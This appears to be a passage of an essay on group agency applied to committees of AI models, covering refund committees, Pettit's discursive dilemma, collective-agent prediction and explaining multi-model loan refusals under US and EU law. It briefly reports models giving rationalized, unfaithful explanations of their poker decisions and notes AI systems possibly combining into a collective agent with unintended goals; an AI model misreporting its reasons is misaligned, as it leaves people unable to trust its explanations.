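For beliefs, the closest precedent is *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which models playing poker kept numerical profiles of their opponents. The researchers raised or lowered one trait at a time, such as aggressiveness, and ran each condition 50 times per model. They compared the results with reruns that used the original profile, to allow for ordinary variation. The models changed their action in about 26% of cases, and the shifts were in the expected direction almost 90% of the time.

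A change rate of 26% is reasonable in poker, where an opponent's style is one consideration among many. It would be far too low for the shop's chair. The policy makes the date a necessary condition, so once the chair accepts that the complaint was late, it should refuse almost every time. The poker study is also a reason to test difficult cases, because the models' explanations were mostly faithful in the first round of betting, but rationalization became much more common once there were shared cards and a longer history to consider.

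### The judge who writes for a divided court

Courts also have one judge write for several, but the others can refuse to sign. On the U.S. Supreme Court, a justice's draft becomes the opinion of the Court only if a majority joins it, and justices can join some parts and not others. In *Arizona v. Fulminante*, five justices signed each part of the Court's opinion, though none agreed with the whole rationale. Justice White wrote the majority opinion on two of the three questions, and Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote it on the third.

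The members in the design by Bandara and colleagues have no such opportunity, because they finish before the chair begins. A designer could add a step that asks each agent separately whether it accepts each premise in the chair's draft. In the first refund case, each premise would get one vote out of three. The chair could then withdraw the letter or, if the shop allows it, send the letter as its own view, as a justice who fails to win a majority can publish a separate opinion.

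The agents' approval would show that they supported the premises, but not that the premises had affected the decision. To test that, the shop would still need to run the chair again with different reports. It should also ask the agents about the premises without showing them the draft, since a persuasive chair may sway them as easily as they sway the chair.

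## A company votes on a safety device: when a group has reasons of its own

The agents on a refund committee may approve every premise in the chair's letter, and a month later approve another letter that contradicts it. Each letter could pass the three tests. Philip Pettit argues that a group with a lasting purpose must keep such contradictions rare, and that a group that does so has beliefs and intentions of its own, including some that no member shares.

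Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines an employee-owned company whose employees must decide whether to forgo a pay rise so that the company can buy protection against electrocution. They agree to forgo it if and only if the danger is serious, the safety measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | The danger is serious | The measure would work | The loss is bearable | Forgo the pay rise |
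|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Employee B | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Employee C | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Majority | accepts, 2–1 | accepts, 2–1 | accepts, 2–1 | rejects, 3–0 |

This follows the same pattern as Nehring's example of three judges who all opposed damages. If the employees vote only on the conclusion, they keep the money. If they vote on the premises, the company buys the protection, although all three employees think it shouldn't.

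Pettit imagines a chairperson who takes a show of hands on each premise and then announces that the company's intention is fixed. At that moment, no employee intends the company to give up the pay rise. The employees will form that intention afterwards, because the company can act only through them, but their intentions will result from the company's intention rather than constitute it.

The company's rationale passes all three tests. Even so, the employees might do better to keep the money if this were the company's only decision. They would both lose the pay and bear the risk from the wiring, so Nehring would give their unanimity more weight here. Pettit's case for voting on the premises depends mainly on what happens when the company makes more than one decision.

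### Keeping to earlier decisions

Pettit's example of a group that decides repeatedly is a political party. In March a majority of its members vote against raising taxes. In June a majority vote to spend more on defence. In September the party has to decide whether to spend more on other things as well.

Suppose the party has three members. One wants to pay for defence by cutting other spending, another wants to pay for other spending by cutting defence, and the third wants to raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is consistent, and none of them has changed their mind since March. But the party votes 2–1 against higher taxes, 2–1 for more defence spending and 2–1 for more spending elsewhere. It cannot do all three without borrowing.

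Pettit's argument that this will happen to any group with a common purpose goes roughly like this:

1. People who pursue a purpose together have to make judgments about what they can do and how best to do it.
2. They usually need to discuss these judgments, so the group builds up a record of what it has decided.
3. Sooner or later the record will settle a new question, because only one answer fits what the group has already said.
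4. A majority may favour a different answer, even if every member is consistent.
5. A group that tolerates such contradictions cannot pursue its purpose effectively, or convince members and outsiders that it is doing so.
6. The group therefore has to impose consistency on its own judgments, and cannot leave this to each member separately.

Pettit calls the last step "collectivizing reason". It doesn't determine which judgment the party should change. The party could drop its plan for more spending, or keep the plan and reverse the decision on taxes. Pettit allows for occasional reversals, but thinks that a party which always revised its past commitments to suit its present wishes would become a laughing-stock, so earlier decisions usually have to serve as premises for later ones.

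This also answers part of Sunstein's defence of agreements without a shared theory. Pettit accepts that members often vote the same way for different reasons, and that such a group then has no common premises to vote on. But its later decisions can still contradict earlier ones, so agreeing case by case only postpones the problem.

The argument is weakest at its fifth step. Real parties win elections while promising incompatible things, and Kornhauser and Sager objected to Pettit that legislatures are rarely consistent over time. Pettit concedes that a group may sometimes live with an inconsistency, openly or covertly, so the argument shows only that a group can't do this all the time. How much inconsistency a group can sustain depends on who is checking. Voters may forget what a party announced in March, but a customer who has kept the shop's last letter will notice if the next one contradicts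 it.

### What makes a group an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit set three conditions for being an agent of any kind. An agent has representational states, such as beliefs, which depict how things are. It has motivational states, such as desires, which specify how it would like things to be. It can also process these states and act on them, intervening when the world doesn't match what it wants. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) calls this a functional conception, on which meeting the three conditions is both necessary and sufficient for agency, whatever the agent is made of.

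Pettit adds that the states have to stay coherent over time. A system that believes *p* and encounters evidence against it must tend to give up the belief. If it believes *p* and learns that *p* implies *q*, it must come to believe *q* or give up another belief. A company can fail this requirement if it takes a majority vote on every question, as the table shows, but can meet it by voting on the premises and deducing the rest.

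Such a company's opinions still come from its employees' opinions, but its opinion on one question can depend on what they think about others. Suppose a second company has three employees who reject all the premises. Everyone there opposes the pay sacrifice, as does everyone at the company in the table, but if both companies vote on the premises, the company in the table makes the sacrifice and the second doesn't. A third company, where everyone accepts all the premises and favours the sacrifice, also makes it. The employees' opinions about the sacrifice therefore don't determine the company's opinion about it, and the company can form one without asking for theirs.

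List and Pettit describe this as supervenience, a philosophical term for dependence without identity. If a group's judgments supervene on its members' judgments, the group's judgments cannot differ unless the members' judgments do too. In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), they argue that this dependence must be "setwise" and not "proposition-wise", meaning that the group's judgment on one proposition depends on the members' whole sets of judgments across many propositions. This gives up independence, which is a technical way to escape the impossibility theorem, but List and Pettit also treat it as a claim about what groups are.

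### Showing the members the contradiction

The premise-based procedure makes a group consistent without anybody having to notice a problem. *Group Agency* also describes a procedure in which the members do notice, and have to deal with it themselves:

1. The group takes a majority vote on each question as it comes up, and checks the result against the judgments it already holds.
2. If the result contradicts them, the group treats it as a straw vote, which binds nobody, and shows the members which judgments conflict.
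3. The members discuss which of these judgments to give up, and vote on that.
4. The group adopts the revised set. If the members cannot settle on one, they try again or set the matter aside for the time being.

In Pettit's company, the employees would discover that they had endorsed every reason for the pay sacrifice and then unanimously refused it. Since all three oppose the sacrifice, they would probably look for a premise to drop, but at first each of them rejects a different one. Suppose Employee C then explains that the cut would leave too little for the rent. The other two, who had thought only of their own finances, now agree that not everyone could bear the loss. The company keeps the pay rise and can explain that, although the danger is serious and the measure would work, the loss would be too heavy. This rationale is consistent and supported, and it is operative if the employees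 would have made the sacrifice had C been able to afford it.

They could also have picked the same premise because it was the easiest one to drop, in which case the company chose its reason to fit its decision. Nobody could tell from the minutes which had happened. The difference may appear the following year, when someone proposes an equal pay cut to fund a pension scheme. Employees who honestly found the loss unbearable will have to say so again or explain what has changed. If the company has to stand by its premises, one chosen for convenience can commit it to a later decision it doesn't want.

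The straw vote does not fit the definition of an aggregation rule very well, since two groups with identical votes can resolve the contradiction differently, but this may be an advantage. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* gives empirical grounds for doubting that rational group beliefs must depend on members' rationality even setwise. It suggests that systematic feedback between the group's rationality and some of the members' dispositions is probably enough to make group agency unmysterious. A simple example is a procedure that reports contradictions to the members and has them respond.

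### Is the group mind a figure of speech?

In the safety decision, the company endorses the pay sacrifice and acts on it, although no employee thinks it should. This is a good counterexample to a simple version of the view, held by many philosophers, that only individuals have beliefs. In this version, which Pettit quotes from Anthony Quinton, statements about a group's beliefs are metaphorical statements about its members' beliefs, so the working class is determined to resist a law if all or most workers are.

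More elaborate accounts are based on what members intend together and know about each other's intentions. In Michael Bratman's account, as Pettit describes it, two people share an intention if each intends that they act, each has this intention because both have it, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Pettit objects that people can meet such conditions while agreeing to let the group believe whatever a majority votes for at the time. The group could then contradict itself as badly as the party did.

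*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) attributes the most sustained opposition to Manuel Velasquez, who argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. In his view, only individuals have conscious minds that literally hold beliefs and purposes, so a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Pettit agrees that groups don't perceive, feel or remember as people do, and describes them as persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". But nothing about a neuron is inherently mental either. If a group forms judgments, revises them in light of evidence and acts on them, Pettit sees no good reason to call this mere appearance.

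Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, revives the opposition with an alternative from anthropology. Michael Tomasello explains human cooperation by individuals' ability to coordinate on a common goal, such as hunting an antelope, and each hunter's knowledge that the others share it. On Spiegel's reading, this accounts for collective behaviour without adding a collective agent to the list of things that exist. Spiegel then argues that List and Pettit's reasons for adding one are merely practical:

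- Describing a group as one agent is often shorter than describing every member, but brevity doesn't prove existence. The laws of thermodynamics are also simpler than a description of every particle, and physicists can reduce them to statistical mechanics.
- The impossibility theorems show that individual views sometimes fail to combine. List and Pettit infer that the group needs a mind of its own, when they could have concluded that the group failed to form a view, or looked for weaker conditions under which it could.
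- The comparison with a mind and its brain assumes what it should prove. There are independent indications that individual minds exist, and none for group minds.

The thermodynamic comparison seems to help List and Pettit as much as Spiegel. The motion of a gas's particles completely accounts for its temperature, yet nobody calls the temperature a fiction. Pettit claims little more than this for groups. He holds that reproducing all the members' judgments, together with their willingness to follow the procedure, would also reproduce the group's judgments. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List likewise says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. A company that votes on its premises has already weakened the conditions by giving up independence. Spiegel and Pettit could recommend the same procedure to the employees and disagree only about what to call the result.

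List and Pettit do sometimes claim more. They hold that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, and that it is hard to predict a group's attitudes from those of its members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that these conclusions don't follow from the fact that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, or from the fact that its belief in one proposition depends on members' attitudes to others. For example, someone who knows how the company's employees voted on the three premises, and that the company follows the premise-based procedure, can predict its decision with certainty. The prediction is hard only for someone who looks instead at the employees' views on the conclusion.

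This dispute matters little for a committee that has to explain itself. Spiegel and Pettit could agree on whether the committee's premises entail its decision and whether it accepted them by its own rule. Pettit's point that a group's reasons have to fit together from one decision to the next holds even if group minds are a figure of speech.

### A committee of models with a record

On the functional conception, a group of models could be an agent. Fourie notes that on List's view, agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware". Most committees of models would still fail the conditions, and the shop's refund committee shows why.

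Suppose two complaints each raise a general question about the shop's policy. In January the committee has to decide whether the thirty days for reporting damage run from the delivery or the order. In February it has to decide whether an email counts as a report or customers must use the website form. In March a customer emails about a broken lamp twenty-five days after the delivery and thirty-five days after the order.

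| | January: the thirty days run from delivery | February: an email counts as a report | March: the customer reported in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Agent 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Agent 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts, 2–1 | accepts, 2–1 | rejects, 2–1 |

Each agent is consistent over the three months, so better models would not solve the problem. If the committee considers the March complaint on its own, it will refuse the refund, and the customer could win the argument by quoting the January and February letters.

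To avoid this, the committee first needs a record of its past cases. A language model has only its training and the prompt to work from, so unless the designer arranges otherwise, the agents deciding a case in March have no access to what the committee decided in January. The record also has to contain the committee's findings on the premises, because a list of refunds paid and refused would not show that the committee had ever decided when the thirty days begin. If the record is kept outside the models, the shop can replace all three and keep the committee's commitments, much as a court keeps its precedents when judges retire.

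Something then has to detect the contradiction. If the committee records its findings in a fixed wording, a short program can do this. With free text, another model would have to recognise that "customers may write to us in any form" bears on a complaint about an email. Parulekar and colleagues' difficulties with matching statements suggest that it would miss some conflicts and report others that don't exist.

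The committee also has to be committed to what it finds in the record, which it isn't if its agents read the earlier rulings and then vote as they like. The shop could adopt the rule that earlier findings stand unless the committee openly votes to reverse one, and that a reversal applies to later customers too. It can test the rule by running the March complaint twice, once with the true record and once with a version in which the January vote went the other way. If the rule works, the committee will pay in the first run and refuse in the second.

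A committee with all of this would be much closer to Pettit's idea of a group agent but would still lack some things that companies have. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, individual acquiescence, authorizing a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. A chair can supply the voice, and the record and its rule can supply the commitment. Acquiescence is more doubtful. In the earlier essay, Pettit counts members who don't vote as endorsing a procedure if everyone knows they could leave or object and they do neither. The shop's agents cannot leave, and they can object only if the designer gives them a way to, so their silence doesn't count as endorsement.

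Pettit also considers the idea that a real agent's behaviour must come from its own internal organisation and not from remote control, but dismisses it as irrelevant to companies, which form their judgments internally. The idea is more relevant to a committee of models, since the shop can rewrite the agents' instructions or edit the record overnight. The shop itself is the better candidate for a group agent. Pettit notes that most real groups delegate decisions to officers and smaller bodies, and the refund committee is one such body, with a purpose that the shop gave it.

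### One agent as a matter of prediction

AI safety researchers have a different reason to ask when several agents form a single agent. Simple AI systems might unintentionally combine into a collective agent whose goals and abilities differ from those of every part, and such a group may not record its deliberations. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, therefore use a test that depends only on behaviour. A group counts as a collective agent if one can predict its joint actions by treating them as the rational pursuit of a goal.

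The prediction has to hold when somebody interferes with the group as well as when it is left alone. Jørgensen and colleagues compare two causal models of the same system. The detailed model contains all the members, while the simpler one replaces some or all of them with a single agent that has a utility function. This function is a formula that scores outcomes by how well they meet the agent's goal. The simpler model is a faithful summary if every intervention it covers leads to the same results in both models.

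Jørgensen and colleagues' basic example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only goal is to predict accurately. The actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly. Neither aims to obtain the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single reward-maximising agent still summarises the pair faithfully.

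The definition needs a safeguard, because anything behaves like an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in response to at least some changes in the rest of the system. They also prove that members whose policies never respond to such changes cannot form a non-trivial collective agent, provided the simpler model keeps enough detail about what the members observe.

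#### Five countries vote on pollution

To measure how well different voting rules turn a group into one agent, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. Pollution brings benefits (a), which shrink as it increases (b), and everyone suffers from the total (d). The values of a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers then lowered a for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium, in which no citizen could do better by acting differently.

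They tried to predict the result by treating each country as if it were a single player with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the country's. The baseline always predicted that pollution would stay at its levels from before the intervention.

| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
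|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG, citizens report how much each level of pollution is worth to them. The rule picks the level with the highest total value and charges citizens for the effect of their reports on others, so that honest reporting is in their interest. This rule did best because adding up formulas of the form above gives another formula of the same form, with the a's, b's and d's summed. A country that maximises its citizens' total utility therefore acts like one large citizen. The median rule follows the citizen in the middle, which comes close. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the whole country. The result depends so much on the draw that treating the country as an agent was worse than assuming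 that nothing had changed.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions. They also say that the philosophical concept of agency involves more than goal-directed behaviour.

#### Predictable without a reason

The method resembles the operative test, but the researchers change what citizens want rather than which premises the group accepts. A country in this simulation has no premises. The numbers in its utility function are the researchers' estimates, which no citizen has voted on or needs to know about.

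Suppose Pettit's company votes only on conclusions, and over ten years it refuses every safety measure that would cost its employees money, always with the pattern of votes in the table. An observer could predict these refusals perfectly by treating the company as an agent that cares more about pay than about safety. But that would be the wrong answer to an injured employee who asked why the company had refused. Two of the three employees thought the danger serious and two thought the loss of pay bearable, so the company never accepted that the money mattered more. Its votes don't support this rationale for the refusals, or any other.

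A group can also have a reason for every decision and still be unpredictable. If the shop picked one of its three agents at random for each complaint and adopted everything that agent accepted, every letter would contain a consistent, supported and operative rationale. In March, the customer with the lamp would get a refund if the shop picked Agent 1. If it picked Agent 2, the shop would tell the customer that emails don't count, and if it picked Agent 3, that the thirty days had started with the order. Two customers with identical complaints could receive contradictory letters on the same day.

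## A loan refused by five models: what a demand for reasons can coherently require

A shop that sends a customer contradictory letters about a vase can usually settle the matter by paying for the vase. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant has more at stake and often has a legal right to some kind of explanation. But a committee can refuse a loan without having found, as a group, any fault that the bank could cite.

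Suppose a bank lends if and only if an applicant has a high enough income, low enough debts and a good record of repaying earlier loans. Five models read an application from Ines. Each model judges whether she meets each of the three conditions and concludes whether the bank should lend to her. The bank then counts the conclusions.

| | Her income is high enough | Her debts are low enough | Her repayment record is good | The bank should lend |
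|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Model 2 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Model 3 | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Model 4 | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Model 5 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Majority | accepts, 4–1 | accepts, 4–1 | accepts, 4–1 | rejects, 3–2 |

The bank refuses the loan, but it cannot truthfully tell Ines that the committee found her income too low. The committee rejected that premise by four votes to one and still turned her down, so the rationale is neither supported nor operative, as in the contract case. The same is true of rationales based on her debts or her repayment record. Telling her that "at least one condition was unmet" would only restate the refusal.

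Each of the three doubts still helped cause the refusal. If Model 3 had accepted her income, the committee would have approved the loan by three votes to two, and the same would have happened if Model 4 or Model 5 had voted for it instead. But none of the doubts is a finding of the committee, so none can justify the refusal.

Refusals like this need not be rare. Suppose an applicant meets all three conditions, and each model is right about each condition 90% of the time, independently of the others. A committee that counts conclusions would refuse this applicant 12.7% of the time. In about four-fifths of those refusals, a majority of the models would have found each condition, taken separately, to be met.

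### What lenders have to explain

In November 2026 Better Markets, a US watchdog group, objected that a federal bank regulator's guidance on AI ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, already requires US lenders that refuse credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that citing only internal standards or a failing score is not enough. A letter stating only that three of five models opposed the loan would probably be inadequate too.

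The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation. Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must name a factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see what that factor has to do with creditworthiness.

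The bank could therefore write to Ines, "Income, existing debts, repayment history." Each factor decided one model's vote against the loan, and each of those votes was necessary for the refusal. The list seems to fit the wording of the interpretation, which covers scoring formulas and human decision-makers but has no example of a committee that votes. Ines would probably read it as a list of three failings, although the committee had judged her satisfactory on all three. Naming only her debts would make the letter simpler but leave out two factors that mattered just as much.

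Regulation B therefore requires lenders to state what caused the refusal. Lenders that use scores already have to do this when no single factor accounts for a low total. The CFPB accepts several methods of choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and to name the factors with the largest shortfalls.

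If the bank treated votes as scores, this method would give Ines an answer. Suppose applicants who only just got a loan averaged 4.6 votes for their income, 4.1 for their debts and 4.1 for their record. Ines had four votes on each, so the bank would name income, where she fell furthest short. She would learn how she compared with those applicants, but four of the five models would still have voted that her income was high enough.

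The duty remains in force, although some of the guidance on it has been withdrawn. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the circular had ruled out the excuse that a lender's technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. But the consumer law organisation NCLC (2025) explained that the withdrawals did not change the statutes, the regulations or their official interpretations. The main amendments to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 concern other matters, including indirect discrimination, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. That same month, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reported the agency's view that using machine-learning models does not relieve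 lenders of their disclosure duties.

A Colorado law takes a different approach from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. This could help Ines more than a list of reasons. If her file includes a debt she has already paid off, correcting it might change Model 4's vote, and she needs only one more.

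#### The European right to know the procedure

The leading case in the European Union began when a mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

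In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reports that the description has to let the person understand which of their personal data went into the decision. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm, and a closed proceeding can deal with any trade secrets that stand in the way, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The court also suggested that it may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

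The word "actually" matters for a committee. The bank might tell Ines that it lends to people who meet its three conditions. Each model applied that principle, but the bank did not, since its committee found that she met all three conditions and still refused the loan. The rule the bank actually follows is to lend if at least three models each find every condition met. A description without this voting rule would omit the part of the procedure that decided her case.

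Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, that person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The system's role might be to decide alone or to advise a loan officer. The "main elements" are closer to reasons than the system's role is, but the article does not define them.

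Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. AlgoSoc argues that the article's practical impact may be limited because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right.

Ines could not use Article 86 yet in any case. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes, but the rules that give them this status do not apply until 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* traces the delay to amendments published in July 2026. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the application dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* make no exception for it. When the delay was still a proposal, the European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025) explained that the article would have no practical effect until the high-risk rules applied, because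 no system would count as high-risk before then. The same is true under the final dates.

Many committees may fall outside the Act even after December 2027. Under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline for public authorities. It isn't obvious whether replacing one of five models would be a significant change.

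| Law | What it asks for | A truthful answer to Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | the principal factors behind the refusal | "Income, existing debts, repayment history." |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | the procedure and principles applied, and the data used | "Five models checked your payslips, loan balances and repayment history against three conditions. We lend if at least three models find every condition met, and two did." |
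| AI Act, Article 86 | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | "The models' vote decided the matter. Three opposed the loan, each because of a different condition." |
| Colorado's law | the use of AI, the data, and a chance to correct them | "We used AI. These are the data it used, and this is how to correct them." |

None of these answers tells Ines which condition the committee found unmet, because there was none.

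### What any committee can tell an applicant

Every committee that votes can disclose its votes and voting rule if the bank keeps the records. The bank should ask each model about each condition at the time of the decision. If it collects only the conclusions and asks about the conditions after a complaint, the models may give different answers than they would have given then.

The bank has to show which doubts came from the same model, because the vote totals for each condition are not enough to explain its decision. Suppose another applicant, Tomas, satisfies Models 1, 2, 4 and 5 on all three conditions, but Model 3 rejects all three. Like Ines, he has four votes to one on every condition, but the bank lends to him by four votes to one. If Ines and Tomas compared letters that contained only the totals for each condition, they could not explain why the bank refused her and lent to him.

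The bank can also find out what would have changed the result. Ines was one vote short, but the votes don't show what would have changed one of them. To learn that, the bank has to change her data and run the committee again, enough times to allow for the models' ordinary variation. Suppose she earns €2,900 a month, and the committee approves her unchanged application in 3 of 50 runs. If her income is raised to €3,200, it approves her in 46 of 50, and if her debt is cut by €2,000 instead, it approves her in 44 of 50. The bank can then tell her that either change would probably have got her the loan.

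This is more useful than the list of factors that might satisfy Regulation B, because it includes amounts. It is also slightly strange, because the bank would be telling Ines that a higher income would have got her the loan, although its committee found her income high enough. Both statements are true, since the extra €300 would have changed the decision by satisfying Model 3, without changing the committee's finding.

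A committee with a chair can run the same comparison, but its decision rule is harder to disclose. A bank that counts votes can tell an applicant exactly how it combined the opinions by stating that a decision takes at least three votes out of five. But an applicant who is told that a sixth model read the five reports and decided learns very little about how the opinions were combined.

### A rationale needs a rule fixed beforehand

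If Ines wants a consistent and supported rationale, the bank has to choose a suitable rule before it sees the votes. The same five opinions lead to different decisions and reasons under different rules.

| Rule | Decision | Reason the bank could give |
|---|---|---|
| Count the conclusions | refuse | none |
| Vote on each condition, then apply the policy | lend | she meets all three conditions |
| Put one model in charge of each condition | depends on who judges what | the findings of the models in charge |
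| Fail a condition if any model rejects it | refuse | she fails all three conditions |
| Vote on the loan first, then on income and debts, and deduce the rest | refuse | her repayment record is poor |

Under the last rule, the bank blames her repayment record only because it considers that condition last. If it considered income last, it would blame her income. The rule that lets any model fail a condition gives a rationale that passes all three tests, but four of the five models disagree with every part of it. A cautious bank might have good grounds for such a rule, but it should tell Ines that, for each condition, at least one model judged that she failed it, since "you fail all three conditions" suggests much more agreement than there was.

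The bank has to fix the rule in advance because otherwise it could find a rule to fit almost any refusal. Suppose it sees from the votes that Model 3 rejected Ines's income, and only then puts Model 3 in charge of income. The bank's rule would now support the reason "Your income was too low." But if Model 3 had accepted her income, the bank could have put Model 4 in charge of debts and refused her anyway, so her income would not be the actual reason for the refusal.

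#### Voting on the conditions

Under the premise-based procedure, the bank refuses a loan only if there is at least one condition that most of the models found unmet, so it can always name such a condition. If it names all of them, the rationale is consistent, supported and operative.

The drawback of voting on the conditions is that the bank will sometimes lend against the advice of most of its models, as it would to Ines. It could even lend against the advice of all five, as the court in Nehring's example ordered damages that all three judges opposed. Someone at the bank would have to defend such a loan if the applicant failed to repay it. As with the model graders, this method also approves more applicants who fail one of the conditions, although it refuses far fewer who meet them all.

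Many lenders would rather weigh the conditions against each other, so that a very high income can make up for heavy debts. A vote on three separate conditions doesn't allow this unless the bank adds a premise to the policy, such as "her income is high enough to make up for her debts". The more such premises the bank adds, the harder the policy becomes to explain.

#### One agent per condition

The bank could divide the work instead. One agent reads the payslips and judges income, another reads the loan balances and judges debts, and a third reads the repayment history. A short program approves the loan if all three conditions are met. No agent judges the loan as a whole, so no majority on the loan can contradict the findings.

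This design makes explanations simple. If the debt agent rejects its condition, the bank can write that Ines's debts were too high and show her the figures the agent used. That premise is supported because the bank's rule makes the agent's finding the committee's finding, and it is operative because the program acts on it. The bank can also withhold irrelevant details from each agent, such as Ines's name and address from the one that judges debts.

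But one mistake is now enough to refuse a qualified applicant. If each agent is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the calculation for someone who meets all three conditions is as follows.

| Design | Judgments needed | Chance of getting the loan |
|---|---|---|
| One agent per condition | 3 | 72.9% |
| Three agents per condition, by majority | 9 | 91.8% |
| All five models on every condition, by majority | 15 | 97.5% |

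To match the last row, a single agent would have to be right about its condition 99.1% of the time. A specialist with better tools might manage that for income, which is mostly arithmetic, but a repayment record with one disputed late payment is harder to judge. If the models make the same mistakes, voting would help less and the gap would narrow.

The decision in Ines's case would depend on which model judged which condition. There are 60 ways to assign three of the five models to the three conditions, one model to each. The bank would lend to her under 32 of them and refuse under 28. Every refusal would come with a clear reason that four of the five models would reject.

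Specialists can also miss evidence that matters for more than one condition. A payslip might show a deduction for a loan that is missing from the list of debts. The income agent would see the deduction but wouldn't assess debts, and the debt agent wouldn't see the payslip. The bank could let agents pass such facts to each other, as long as it records what they pass on.

### The combination that no committee can guarantee

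Ines might reasonably ask the bank for all of the following:

- a decision on her loan and a finding on every condition;
- findings that justify the decision under the bank's policy;
- a majority of the models behind every finding and behind the decision.

Given the votes in her case, the bank can't meet all three demands. The majority findings require it to lend, but a majority of the models opposes lending. More capable models would remove the problem only if they stopped disagreeing in this pattern. The impossibility theorems show that changing the voting rule generally means giving up something else.

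The bank can always meet two of the demands. If it votes on the conditions and deduces the decision from the results, some decisions will lack majority support. If it takes a majority vote on everything, its findings will sometimes contradict its decision. It can also postpone the decision whenever the majority votes contradict each other.

Postponing is practical because the bank can pass those applications to a loan officer, who would have to either name a condition that the applicant fails or approve the loan. The officer's finding would be the bank's reason if the bank's rule gives the officer that authority. If each model is 90% accurate, as assumed earlier, about 10% of the applicants who meet all the conditions would go to the officer.

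Regulation B covers a similar arrangement. When a credit score falls into a grey band and a person then reviews and refuses the application, the CFPB expects the lender to draw its reasons from both stages. By analogy, the bank might have to tell Ines about the models' doubts as well as the officer's finding.

A regulator that wrote all three demands into law would make some applications impossible to decide legally. It could coherently require the bank to choose in advance which demand to drop when the three conflict, and to publish how often it drops it. It could also require the bank to name an unmet condition whenever it refuses a loan. The bank could comply by having its models vote on each condition, though it would sometimes have to lend when most of them were against the loan.

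### Are the votes explanation enough?

The bank might reply that Ines doesn't need what she is asking for. Five models assessed her application, and she can read the doubts recorded in three of the assessments. That is a full and truthful account of how the bank reached its decision. It is better than a fluent letter from a chair that falsely gives a single reason for the committee's decision, and she can use it to see what to contest in an appeal. Judges on divided courts similarly publish separate opinions.

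Regulation B offers some support for this reply. Several lenders may refuse an applicant through one joint notice, and if the notice gives their reasons, it must show which reasons belong to which lender. The rule doesn't require the lenders to share a reason. But each lender made its own decision, and the applicant could go back and ask any of them to reconsider. Ines received one refusal from one bank, and the models' votes matter to her only because the bank decided to count them.

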